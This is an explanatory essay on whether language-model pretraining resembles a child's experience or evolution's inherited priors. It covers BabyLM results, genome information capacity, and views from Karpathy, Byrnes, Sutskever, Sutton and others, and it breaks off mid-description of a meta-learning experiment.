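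The organizers also supplied a collection of text. More than half of the original version was transcribed or scripted speech. Film subtitles were the largest part, at 31%. Speech addressed to children made up only 5%, because fewer than 10 million words of it have been transcribed.

The main test of grammar is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "The pictures of the boat are old" and "The pictures of the boat is old". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. GLUE is a group of comprehension tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the small models train on labelled examples of each task before being tested on it. MSGS tests which kind of rule a model learns when its training examples fit both a superficial rule,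 such as whether the sentence contains "the", and a grammatical one, such as whether it contains an adjective. The model's score on new examples, where the two rules give different answers, ranges from −1 if it always follows the superficial rule to 1 if it always follows the grammatical one.

These are some results from the first round, which drew 162 models from 31 teams, as Warstadt and colleagues report them.

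| Model | Pretraining text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa | about 28 billion words | 87% | 79% | 0.24 |
| ELC-BERT (winner) | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT (winner) | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Best ordinary model | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 |
| Best ordinary model | 10 million words | 63% | 62% | 0.10 |

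Charpentier and Samuel's ELC-BERT combined several known improvements to the standard network design and let each layer draw on the outputs of all earlier layers. Trained on 100 million words, it slightly beat Llama 2 on BLiMP, although Llama 2 was trained on about 20,000 times as much text. Another entry reached 86%, around three points below the human score. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that models had not yet reached human level on this much text but would probably do so within a few years.

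### How much the small models really used

The winning model was trained on its 100 million words more than 450 times, for a total of at least 45 billion words. A person exposed to 30,000 words a day would take about 4,000 years to reach that total. On the 10-million-word track, the model went through the text more than 2,000 times. The organizers had set no limit on repetition, partly because people can remember what they have heard and learn from it again. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that the organizers give no evidence for comparing repeated training to human memory, and that the comparison assumes a lot about how children learn grammar.

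This rereading would add to the experience in Chollet's formula, since a network that needs to read a sentence 450 times misses much of the information in it on each reading. The first BabyLM round therefore showed that 100 million words contain enough information for a good BLiMP score, but not that a network can extract it as efficiently as a child.

In 2025 the organizers limited training to about ten passes through the text. On the Strict track that is a billion words, still equal to 91 years of listening. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most accurate new entry on that track was a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words. It averaged 58.4 on the language tasks. The organizers also retrained the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in gaps. Its best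 version under the new limit scored 63.0. On the 10-million-word track, a new entry beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3 with a training method that concentrated on the words the model predicted least accurately.

In the first and third rounds, changes to the network's design or its training objective worked best. The most popular idea, presenting easy text before hard text as a teacher would, mostly didn't help.

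Extra text can also influence a small model indirectly, through training data written by a larger model. Bazin and colleagues note that GPT-BERT's original training text was one third BabyLM's collection, one third educational web pages and one third Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like passages. A much larger language model wrote Cosmopedia, so part of GPT-BERT's 100 million words came from a far bigger pretraining run.

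Under the 2026 rules described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), a small model may learn from text that a large teacher model writes for it, and only the words it receives count toward its limit. If it learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word, everything the teacher read counts as well. The organizers' line between experience and inheritance is partly a matter of convenience, because a page of the teacher's text also carries some of what the teacher learned.

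### Pictures, conversation and the latest scores

The competition also offers some evidence on the objections about seeing and interacting. In 2024 and 2025, one track let teams train models on pictures along with text, but no entry in it beat the organizers' own models. Charpentier and colleagues think the track's design may be partly to blame, because teams received ready-made numerical descriptions of the images and could not train the visual part of the network.

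The 2025 BabyLM round added an interaction track. In the winning entry, a small model wrote the end of a story, and a version of Llama scored the ending for coherence, readability and creativity. Training then adjusted the small model's weights to raise its scores. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, against 54.1 for the organizers' interactive model and 63.0 for the best text-only one. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model that learned from dialogue and did worse than the organizers' interactive model on almost every task. On Zorro, a grammar test that uses words familiar to children, it scored 65.5% against 77.7%, though the organizers' model had trained on the full BabyLM collection.

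These results count against the idea that adding interaction to an ordinary network will close the gap. We can infer less from them about children, because a score from Llama is a poor imitation of a parent who follows the child's gaze and points at things, and a child's brain may be built to use such help in a way these networks are not.

For 2026 the organizers folded both tracks into the main ones and added a track in which models divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that, as of 6 May, the best score in any of the three languages was 80.75%, on the English BLiMP. The tests have also broadened. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists tasks on world knowledge and on keeping track of objects as they move between boxes. It also lists tests that compare a model's predictions with people's reading times and with the ages at which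 children learn particular words.

No model has yet achieved the human-level result that Warstadt and colleagues expected. In September 2026, Bazin and colleagues compared the best models from the first three rounds and from related studies. They found none trained on 100 million words or fewer that consistently performed at human level on any test of grammar. The top BLiMP score was GPT-BERT's 86%, the same as the best score in 2023. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group's majority judgment reaches 96%.

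Even 86% somewhat overstates the models' ability. The highest scores come from models that can see the words on both sides of a gap, which a listener can't do. A model with GPT-2's design, which only predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on 100 million words. The models also do worse on the constructions that linguists care about most. On PoSH-Bench, which tests these, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and on question formation it scored barely above chance whether trained on 10 million or 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children handle grammar much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words.

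BabyLM models also lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which makes large models look like quick learners. When the organizers tested them this way, the scores were close to chance. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the circuits a network needs for in-context learning appear only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the Strict allowance. If pretraining gives a model its ability to learn from context, the number of words a child hears is too small to provide it, at least with current methods.

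### Whether children simply get better data

Perhaps parents speak in a way that makes language easy to learn, and a model trained on such speech would need far less text. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested this by training copies of GPT-2 from scratch on 29 million words each, changing only the text. Some copies got transcribed conversations between children and caregivers. Others got Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, BabyLM's mixture, or conversations that GPT-4 invented for children of different ages.

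The model trained on real child conversation scored 78.3% on Zorro, compared with 78.2% for Wikipedia, 81.0% for subtitles and 82.9% for the BabyLM mixture. Child conversation came last on a test of how closely the models' measures of similarity between word meanings matched people's judgments, with a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.42 for the mixture. The researchers also trained RoBERTa, a network that fills in missing words. It scored 58% on Zorro when trained on real child conversation and 79% when trained on GPT-4's imitation, which again came from a model trained on an enormous amount of text.

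The order of the conversations had little effect on the score. GPT-2 scored 75.6% when trained on them in order of the child's age, 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order. Shuffling the lines within each conversation lowered the score from 78.3% to 77.3%, and lowered the score on the test of word meanings by more.

Feng and colleagues conclude that children learn efficiently because of how they learn, not because they get better data. The claim about how children learn goes a little beyond the experiment. The team tested transcripts, which leave out tone of voice, gestures and whatever the speaker was pointing at, and about 90% of the conversations involved children aged two to five. They showed that the words parents choose, and the order in which children hear them, are of no special use to two standard networks. Speech to children could still suit a child's brain. For example,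 Bazin and colleagues mention that children may respond to whether the speaker is their caregiver, which a transcript doesn't convey to a network.

### Eight models on the same sentences

Ziv and colleagues asked how models' handling of difficult grammar changes as exposure grows. They converted the training text of eight models into years of human listening, treating a token as a word and assuming 30,000 words a day. Two small models had the equivalent of 10 months of transcribed child conversation. Three others had 1, 8 and 9 years. BERT had 320 years, GPT-2 had 730, and a Llama 3.2 model trained on about 9 trillion tokens had 821,250.

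One test used sentences such as "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon." This is awkward but grammatical English, because "who" stands for both the person John is talking to and the person who will be annoyed. Adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical. The researchers gave each model the sentence up to and including "annoy" and compared the probabilities of "soon" and "you" as the next word. They used 10,000 such pairs for each construction.

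Another test relied on a rule that English speakers follow without being taught. "Who did you say loves Sue?" is fine, but "Who did you say that loves Sue?" is not. Children get almost no direct evidence about this. Ziv and colleagues cite a count of 11,308 utterances addressed to children. None was a question of the second kind, and only two asked about any part of a clause beginning with "that". A learner can't conclude that a sentence is wrong just because they haven't heard it, since they haven't heard most good sentences either.

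On every construction, every model except Llama chose the ungrammatical continuation in the large majority of cases. A model passed if it gave the right word even a slightly higher probability, so GPT-2's failure after the equivalent of 730 years is striking. The choice of words may partly explain this. "Annoy you" is a very common phrase and "annoy soon" is a very rare one, so a model could have learned something about the construction and still give "you" a higher probability. That would explain why the models did worse than guessing. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, because Llama has many more weights than the other models and was trained on much more text.

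Still, none of the models trained on about as many words as a child hears showed the preference that English speakers have. If pretraining counts as experience, the Llama model needed hundreds of thousands of years' worth of language to acquire that preference. If pretraining counts as prior knowledge, Llama's success is no evidence about quick learning, because the model had acquired the preference before the test.

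### What success and failure would mean

An old argument in linguistics, the poverty of the stimulus, motivates these tests. Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear is compatible with countless grammars, and that children all settle on the right one because they are born with knowledge that rules out most of the others. A general-purpose network starts without such knowledge. If it learned English grammar from 50 million words, presented once and in the form that children hear them, then those words would contain enough information to learn the grammar without rich innate knowledge of it.

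Some researchers think language models have already refuted Chomsky. Bazin and colleagues reply that results from models trained on small amounts of text don't support this. They are right about the harder constructions, but the evidence on simpler grammar is more favorable to the models. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who helped organize BabyLM, conclude that models can learn robust generalizations from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in ways that resemble human learning. Even if models succeeded completely, innate knowledge could still help explain why languages around the world share patterns. Ziv and colleagues point out that a theory in which children are born expecting those patterns might account for them better.

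Failure is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes. BabyLM networks could be missing knowledge about grammar, as Chomsky would say. They could also be missing a better general method of learning, a way to use what a speaker is looking at, or a memory that retains more from hearing a sentence once. A child has all of these to some degree, and any of them would reduce the number of words needed. Bazin and colleagues therefore say that the failures do not prove that grammar can't be learned without innate knowledge of it.

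To find out what small models lack, researchers have to add one thing and keep the number of words the same. Some have done this by training a network on artificial patterns before training it on language. Pretraining on trillions of tokens supplies many possible missing pieces at once, including facts, grammar and ways of learning, so researchers can't tell from a large model's success which one the small models lacked.

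## Whether pretraining resembles evolution

BabyLM networks start from random weights, while children start with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, which a word count leaves out. If pretraining does for a model what evolution did for the child, it is unfair to count the model's trillions of tokens but not the evolution that produced the child's brain. Several people who build or study AI have argued about this in public, many of them in interviews with Patel.

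### Knowledge and the ability to learn

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's early researchers, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He gave the zebra as an example of what evolution can do. It runs after its mother within minutes of birth, with no time to practise, so it must have inherited most of that ability. Karpathy said that developers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet. The result is a network with a lot of knowledge and some intelligence built in, which they can then train in other ways.

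Patel objected that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge during their lives, not really knowledge itself. Pretraining does give a model knowledge, so the comparison seems to fail. But he suggested that it could still hold, because pretraining might also teach a network how to learn.

Karpathy partly agreed with the objection and replied that pretraining does two separate things. The network picks up facts, and it develops internal circuits for abilities such as in-context learning. He thinks the facts may even be a handicap, because models rely on them too much and do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep the strategies for solving problems, which he calls the "cognitive core".

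These two products of pretraining are close to Chollet's knowledge priors and meta-learning priors, and they are just as hard to tell apart. But Karpathy's proposal would at least let researchers test whether they can be separated. If researchers deleted most of a model's facts and it still learned new tasks from its context as quickly as before, the facts would have had little to do with its quick learning. If it learned more slowly with each batch of facts they deleted, there would be no clean way to separate what it knows from how it learns.

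Patel's account of evolution is also a little too simple, because animals do inherit some specific knowledge. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and that mice raised by a foster mother of another species still dig the kind their biological parents dug. In other cases, animals inherit a framework and learn what goes in it. Rats, for example, have brain cells that each respond to a particular place. These cells start working the first time a young rat explores outside the nest, but the rat has to learn the places. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise describes the genome as containing both innate priors and the mechanisms people use to learn throughout life.

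### How much a genome can hold

Patel also argued that evolution can pass on to a person only what fits into "three gigabytes of DNA", whereas a model's weights correspond to a whole trained brain.

Three gigabytes is about four times too high. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 0.78 \text{ gigabytes}$$

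The higher figure may come from computer files that store the genome as text, using one byte per letter. A person inherits two copies of the genome, totaling 1.55 gigabytes, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds very little information. The correction helps Patel's argument because it makes the ratio of model size to genome size four times as large.

| | Calculation | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
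| Human genome | 3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits | 0.78 |
| Patel's figure | – | 3 |
| Weights of a 70-billion-weight model | 70 billion × 16 bits | 140 |
| Full wiring diagram of a human brain | 100 trillion connections × 37 bits | about 460,000 |

The weights of a fairly small modern model take up about 180 times as much space as the genome, and the genome has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain.

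The last row follows Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one of $10^{11}$ neurons takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would need at least $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador rounds this to at least six orders of magnitude, and 1,000 connections per neuron is a low figure. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome is large enough to specify every connection. The human genome can only contain rules for wiring a brain. A very simple one would be "connect to your four nearest neighbors".

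Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and thinks it could be an advantage. General rules compress well and one-off details don't, so the details tend to get lost on the way from one generation to the next. Zador points out that the brain's visual and auditory areas have quite similar wiring, which suggests that one set of rules serves for many tasks. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so nothing seems to have prevented ours from being larger. (This last point is weak, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequence.)

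Pretraining has no bottleneck this tight. A child doesn't start with a copy of a parent's adult brain, but every new session with a model starts with an exact copy of all 140 gigabytes, including any trivia left over from training.

Chollet adds a second limit in a footnote to his 2019 paper. Natural selection passes information from the environment to the genome very slowly, and only if the information affects survival and reproduction and stays true for a very long time. He concludes that people are unlikely to be born with much knowledge that other primates lack. If he is right, newborns have no counterpart to most of the facts in a model's weights, such as the capital of Peru.

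A gigabyte of memorized web pages and a gigabyte of rules for building a brain differ greatly in how useful they are to a learner. Dividing 0.78 by 140 treats them as equal, so the result, about half a percent, is not a sound estimate of how much of pretraining should count as a prior.

### What fits through the bottleneck

A short program can be a very good learner. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This one-sentence instruction describes a network with millions of weights. Finding that network takes a great deal of computing, but the program that does so need not be long. The code that defines and trains a simple language model can be a few hundred lines long, not counting general-purpose software libraries.

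In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a reason to expect this. A program that recognizes trucks has to be complicated because trucks come in many shapes and colors. But a learning algorithm can rest on a few simple principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again and that things are often made of other things. So the genome's size limits how many separate facts people can inherit, but we can't infer much from it about how good their inherited way of learning is.

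The genome may also have room for more specific knowledge than the arithmetic suggests. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues built a small artificial genome in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). One network, with about 600,000 weights, learned to read handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 weights, served as its genome. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large one and produced a strength for the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large one from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle.

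By the end, the small network could generate a large one that read 94% of new digits correctly without any training of its own. Guessing would score 10%, and a fully trained network scored about 98%. A still smaller genome, about a thousandth of the size of the large network, gave 79% accuracy, so a short code can evidently carry a specific skill.

Starting from a genome didn't make the networks learn faster, which surprised the researchers. In a harder test with color photographs, a network generated from a genome started at 76% accuracy but then improved only as fast as an ordinary network that had already reached 76%. A network with a genome for digits was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognize clothes. The one encouraging result was that a network reading house numbers had an advantage if its first two layers came from a genome for the photographs. The advantage was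 greater than if the researchers had copied those layers directly from a trained network. That fits Zador's idea that the bottleneck keeps what is general. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a later experiment of the same kind, also found that networks built from a small genome had simpler patterns of connections than networks trained directly.

Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment selected genomes for high accuracy at birth, not for how quickly their networks learned, so it doesn't measure how much a genome could help with learning. It does show that Patel overstated his case if he meant that a genome is too small to pass on knowledge.

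### Did evolution train the brain or design it?

Evolution could have left the brain partly trained, or it could have produced a good design that still has to be trained from nothing. Byrnes argues for the second. In his comparison, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, a person's learning during life corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained program in use. On this view, evolution resembles a search over network designs, learning rules and reward functions, which human engineers do for a language model.

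Engineers can wire an image-recognition network to look for the same patterns in every part of a picture. This makes it learn very differently from a plain network that sees the same pictures, but nobody would call the choice of wiring pretraining, because the network still starts with random weights and can't recognize anything until it is trained.

Byrnes bases this on a hypothesis about the brain, which he sets out in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. He thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, starts out useless, in the sense that its first signals help the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only by learning. The genome supplies a learning rule, a large-scale layout and various settings. Inborn behavior comes from the brainstem and hypothalamus, which make up most of the rest. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit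 that detects birds overhead connects directly to another circuit that makes them run.

The inborn parts can also guide what the others learn. In an invented example from Byrnes, a bird's brainstem can recognize a good song but can't produce one, and the rest of the brain learns to sing by trial and error, using the brainstem's response as feedback. In a December 2025 interview with Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone similarly suggested that much of what evolution contributed may be in the brain's loss functions, the measures of error that its different areas learn to reduce. If different loss functions switch on at different ages, they act as a curriculum.

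On Byrnes's view, training a model corresponds to a person's learning, so pretraining tokens count as experience. Zador, by contrast, argues that animals are born with highly structured connections, that most of what they do is innate, and that this structure lets them learn the rest quickly. If that is true of the human cortex, people start with something closer to a partly trained network, and at least some of pretraining corresponds to evolution.

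Studies of newborns could in principle settle this, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Byrnes notes that a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds, so it has had a lot of time to learn. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick theirs out. And if a newborn does something useful, it is hard to tell which part of the brain is responsible. Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists share his view.

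### The case that training is evolution

The AI researcher Jacob Buckman takes almost the opposite position. *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* lists ways in which training a network differs from human learning. Training is a separate phase from use, it takes far more text than any person reads, and teaching a network one skill can ruin another. Buckman thinks these differences look puzzling only because people compare training with human learning instead of evolution. Evolution also takes vast amounts of experience and can also lose old abilities, such as our ancestors' ability to breathe underwater (a reader's example). Buckman compares human learning to in-context learning, which is quick and needs only a few examples.

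Evolution also shares a mathematical similarity with training. Under certain assumptions, the average change in a trait from one generation to the next follows the slope of fitness, so evolution, like training, moves in the direction of greatest local improvement.

Evolution used a lot of data. Zador mentions quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. If each of a quadrillion animals contributed only one second of its life, that would be about 30 seconds for every one of the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's model. If we count their ancestors' experience, people therefore needed much more experience than any language model. Very little of that experience reached the genome, though, which makes evolution an extreme case of the wasted exposure that separates the two readings of Chollet's formula.

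Buckman admits that the comparison isn't perfect, since models already have more weights than the genome has room for, and at the start of a session they can do far more than a newborn baby. These are serious problems for deciding what counts as experience, because human lawyers aren't born able to write a legal contract but learn how during life.

The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), also argue that training is evolution and not learning, but they use the point to defend universal grammar, Chomsky's idea that people have inborn grammatical knowledge, against the claim that language models refute it. They reply that the models evolved language in an environment made of text, rather than learning it in the relevant sense, and may have ended up with something like the inborn knowledge that people have. The models' success would then be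 no evidence about how children learn.

The essay exaggerates the resemblance. It defines evolution as blind variation followed by selection across a population, but pretraining usually adjusts a single network, and each adjustment is calculated to reduce the error. According to the essay, models go through billions of updates, more "generations" than in the whole history of life. Developers typically process millions of tokens per update, so 15 trillion tokens allow a few million updates at most. Bacteria that divided once a day since life began would have gone through more than a trillion generations.

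Pretraining and evolution also differ in what they change. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) points out that when engineers use artificial evolution to find a network's final weights, the result is like an animal whose brain stops changing at birth. Natural selection changes the state from which an animal begins to learn. A pretrained model resembles both, since its weights are frozen but it can still learn from its context.

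This is a problem for the label in the essay's title. The label comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used "Darwinian creature" for an organism whose behavior can't change with experience. Such a creature couldn't learn a language, yet Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro predict that a trained model should learn a new human language from relatively little data and should struggle, as people do, with an invented language that breaks the rules of universal grammar.

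The prediction is still useful, because the view that pretraining is prior knowledge depends on something like it being true. But confirming it would not show that training is evolution, since experience can also make later learning easier. Someone who has already learned five languages, for example, usually finds the sixth easier.

### Amodei's position in between

Zador anticipated much of this argument in 2019. He noted that "lifetime" and "experience" are not well defined for an artificial network, and suggested that "supervised evolution" would describe training about as accurately, or inaccurately, as "supervised learning". A network's training has to accomplish what evolution and lifetime learning together accomplish in animals.

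In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei turned this mixture into a scale of four human processes, from slowest to fastest: evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. He put pretraining between the first two and in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning, so neither matches a single human process on the scale.

| | What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to a person's learning |
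|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Engineers' design work | Training |
| Buckman | Training | In-context learning |
| Amodei | Nothing exactly; pretraining comes between evolution and learning | Nothing exactly; in-context learning comes between long-term and short-term learning |

Patel argued that if pretraining is like evolution, the amount of data it needs is no cause for concern, and in-context learning should then give us a model that learns on the job as efficiently as a person. He asked why, in that case, companies build simulated workplaces to train models in particular skills, such as using the messaging program Slack. A new employee can learn these skills without practising in hundreds of simulated offices.

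Amodei answered that the aim isn't to cover every skill, and he compared the environments to early pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words, which he remembers as mostly fan fiction, and it didn't generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages, and it generalized. He expects models to generalize in the same way as companies move from training on mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks. He also puts this later training in the same place between evolution and learning, so on his view the environments are also part of what a model starts with.

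This explains why a company would want a wide variety of environments. It doesn't explain why the endowment is still incomplete after trillions of tokens of pretraining, when people can learn to use Slack even though their evolution included no practice with anything similar and their lives fairly little. Amodei said he doesn't know the full answer. Testing models on software that was in none of their training environments would show whether he is right about generalization. If a model needed a new environment for each new program, it would be hard to keep calling the earlier environments an endowment.

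### Mathematics and programming

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argues that inheritance can't explain all of people's advantage. He made the argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

Sutskever starts with abilities that inheritance explains well. Our ancestors needed to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may well have an extraordinary prior for those things. He remembers being excited about cars at five and thinks he could already recognize them well enough to drive. Five-year-olds have spent most of their time at home and haven't seen much variety, so inheritance probably helped.

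But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people can still learn them quickly and reliably. Sutskever infers that whatever makes people good learners is probably "not so much a complicated prior" as some more basic principle of learning. Present AI systems lack it, in his view. (He mentions another possibility, that human neurons do more computation than most researchers think.)

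The argument doesn't establish where the better learning method came from, though evolution is the obvious candidate. Sutskever denies that people inherited knowledge about each subject. In Chollet's terms, he thinks the human advantage is a meta-learning prior and therefore part of intelligence. On this view, calling pretraining a prior wouldn't excuse models' weaker performance, since people do better even in subjects where they had no head start.

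People may have had a head start in mathematics if they can reuse much older abilities for it. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called reasoning a thin veneer that works only because far older knowledge of sensing and moving supports it. Geometry could draw on the ability to navigate, and arithmetic on a sense of small quantities that other animals share.

If evolution shaped human intelligence around particular problems, people should be good at new problems that resemble those and bad at ones that don't. In Chollet's example, people shown a few points on a page quickly find a nearly perfect shortest route through all of them, apparently by eye. Asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Animals have long needed to find short routes but never the longest one. People are also very good at fitting shapes together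 in two dimensions, worse in three and practically unable to do it in four. A completely general way of learning would not obviously produce these gaps.

These examples show how well people perform, but Sutskever's claim is about how fast they learn. The examples also don't show how an ability to find short routes would help anyone debug a program. Something has to adapt the old ability to the new use, and that may be the general principle Sutskever has in mind. A better test would compare how fast people and models learn a subject that has nothing to do with space, objects, number or language. Such a subject would be hard to invent and harder to explain to the participants.

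Mathematics has also changed to suit its learners. Generations of mathematicians and teachers kept the notations and explanations that people could follow and dropped many that they couldn't. People may find mathematics easier to learn partly because of this history, which is neither a prior in the student's brain nor a better learning method.

When Patel asked about pretraining, Sutskever said that it is an attempt to play the role of both evolution and the first 15 or so years of life, but that it differs greatly from each. A 15-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but somehow knows it more deeply. Evolution may also have given people useful emotions, which pretraining doesn't easily provide. Sutskever thinks emotions may act as an inborn sense of how well things are going, which people use long before they know the final result. He had read about a man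 who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever didn't rule out that a model could get such a sense from text.

### Sutton's rejection of both labels

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, thinks pretraining is neither experience nor a prior. Reinforcement learning is the study of systems that learn from rewards by trying things out. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he defined experience as what actually happens in a learner's life. The learner does something, sees what follows, and learns from that. A language model learns from records of what people did, and never finds out what would have happened if it had acted itself.

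Patel then suggested that imitation could at least provide a good prior. A model trained on a lot of text will get some answers right on its first try, and training with rewards can build on those. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about what is true, so there has to be a truth to check it against. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. But when a language model talks to someone, he said, nothing defines the right thing to say, so there can be no prior knowledge.

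Patel answered that the model does make a prediction, of the next token, and that training corrects it whenever it is wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is something for the model to say, and that a real prediction would be about how the world responds. Patel pointed out that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton agreed but said the actual reply doesn't surprise the model in any way that matters, because the model doesn't change as a result.

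Patel's argument about truth is the stronger one. During pretraining, the truth is the next word that someone actually wrote. A pretrained model therefore has a prior about text, in the ordinary statistical sense. It also assigns probabilities to whatever a user might type. The user's reply doesn't change the weights, but it becomes part of the context and changes all the predictions that follow.

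Sutton's point about action is stronger. Knowing what people tend to write is different from knowing what works, since a model could predict a bad doctor's notes perfectly. But once developers add training with rewards, the rewards define success and the pretrained weights determine which actions the model tries first, which makes the weights a prior by Sutton's own standard. Patel said that the models that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such a system could have a goal but said mathematics is a special case, because it consists of working out consequences, whereas facts about the physical world have to be learned by acting in it.

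Sutton's definition of experience is harder to apply than it looks. He accepts that animals learn to predict without reward, by noticing that one thing follows another. A child who overhears a conversation is doing that, and so, in a way, is a network that reads a transcript of it. The remaining difference is that the conversation is part of the child's life and the child can join in. That may matter a lot for learning, but it supports only the claim that text is a poor kind of experience, which is weaker than Sutton's claim.

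### Culture as a third source

Patel also thought children learn by copying adults. Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and that psychologists recognize no basic process of learning by imitation in animals. When Patel brought up school, Sutton called it an exception that should not guide a theory of learning, since squirrels learn all about the world without it.

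Patel then described an example from the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from finding the seal to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no one could work all of them out alone. People found methods that worked over many generations, and each new hunter has to start by copying the elders, perhaps with small improvements. Sutton agreed with this account but considered such copying a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. He thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

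Sutton may be right about the proportions if the question is how a squirrel-like mind works, but they are different if the question is where an adult's skills come from. A hunter's methods come from culture, not from genes or the hunter's own discoveries. A hunter who learned alone would have to repeat generations of other people's mistakes, some of them fatal.

Pretraining text is largely a record of culture. Van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro make this point when they describe the environment in which models "evolve" as the collective product of human thought. This is also the strangest part of their comparison, because natural selection never worked from a written record. A calculus textbook saves a model and a student the same work, so culture gives neither an unfair advantage over the other. But the student's reading counts as experience, and it is hard to see why a model's training on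 the same textbook should count as evolution.

Evolution and language-model training also introduce imitation and rewards in opposite orders. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel wrote that evolution first produced creatures that learn from rewards and can choose when to imitate. Developers of language models started with a pure imitator and then used rewards to give it goals. He added that this approach might not work. A young hunter already wants to eat and can judge which elder is worth copying, whereas a network with random weights has no such preferences and is trained to imitate good and bad writers alike.

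Training on a single page about seal hunting both teaches a hunting method and helps a network that started blank become able to learn from explanations, an ability that people may get largely from their genes. Developers therefore can't separate the tokens that do the work of evolution from those that do the work of a lifetime's learning.

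## Networks given a prior before they see any language

Pretraining teaches a network both facts and ways of learning. Researchers can separate the two by pretraining on artificial sequences, which can train a network to find patterns but can't teach it English words or Chinese grammar because they contain neither. When the network is first given real text, it has a prior about how sequences work but no knowledge of the language.

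### Practice at learning new languages

R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University built such a network in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They started from formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They used a program that generates such rules by combining a few operations, such as joining two pieces, choosing between them, repeating a piece, or nesting copies of it inside each other. The program produces simple rules much more often than complicated ones, so it amounts to a Bayesian prior that favors simple languages.

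To get this prior into a network, they had the program invent 25,000 languages and did the following with each one:

1. Make a temporary copy of the network.
2. Train the copy on 10 to 200 strings from the language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Calculate how different starting weights would have reduced the copy's errors, and move the original network's weights slightly in that direction.

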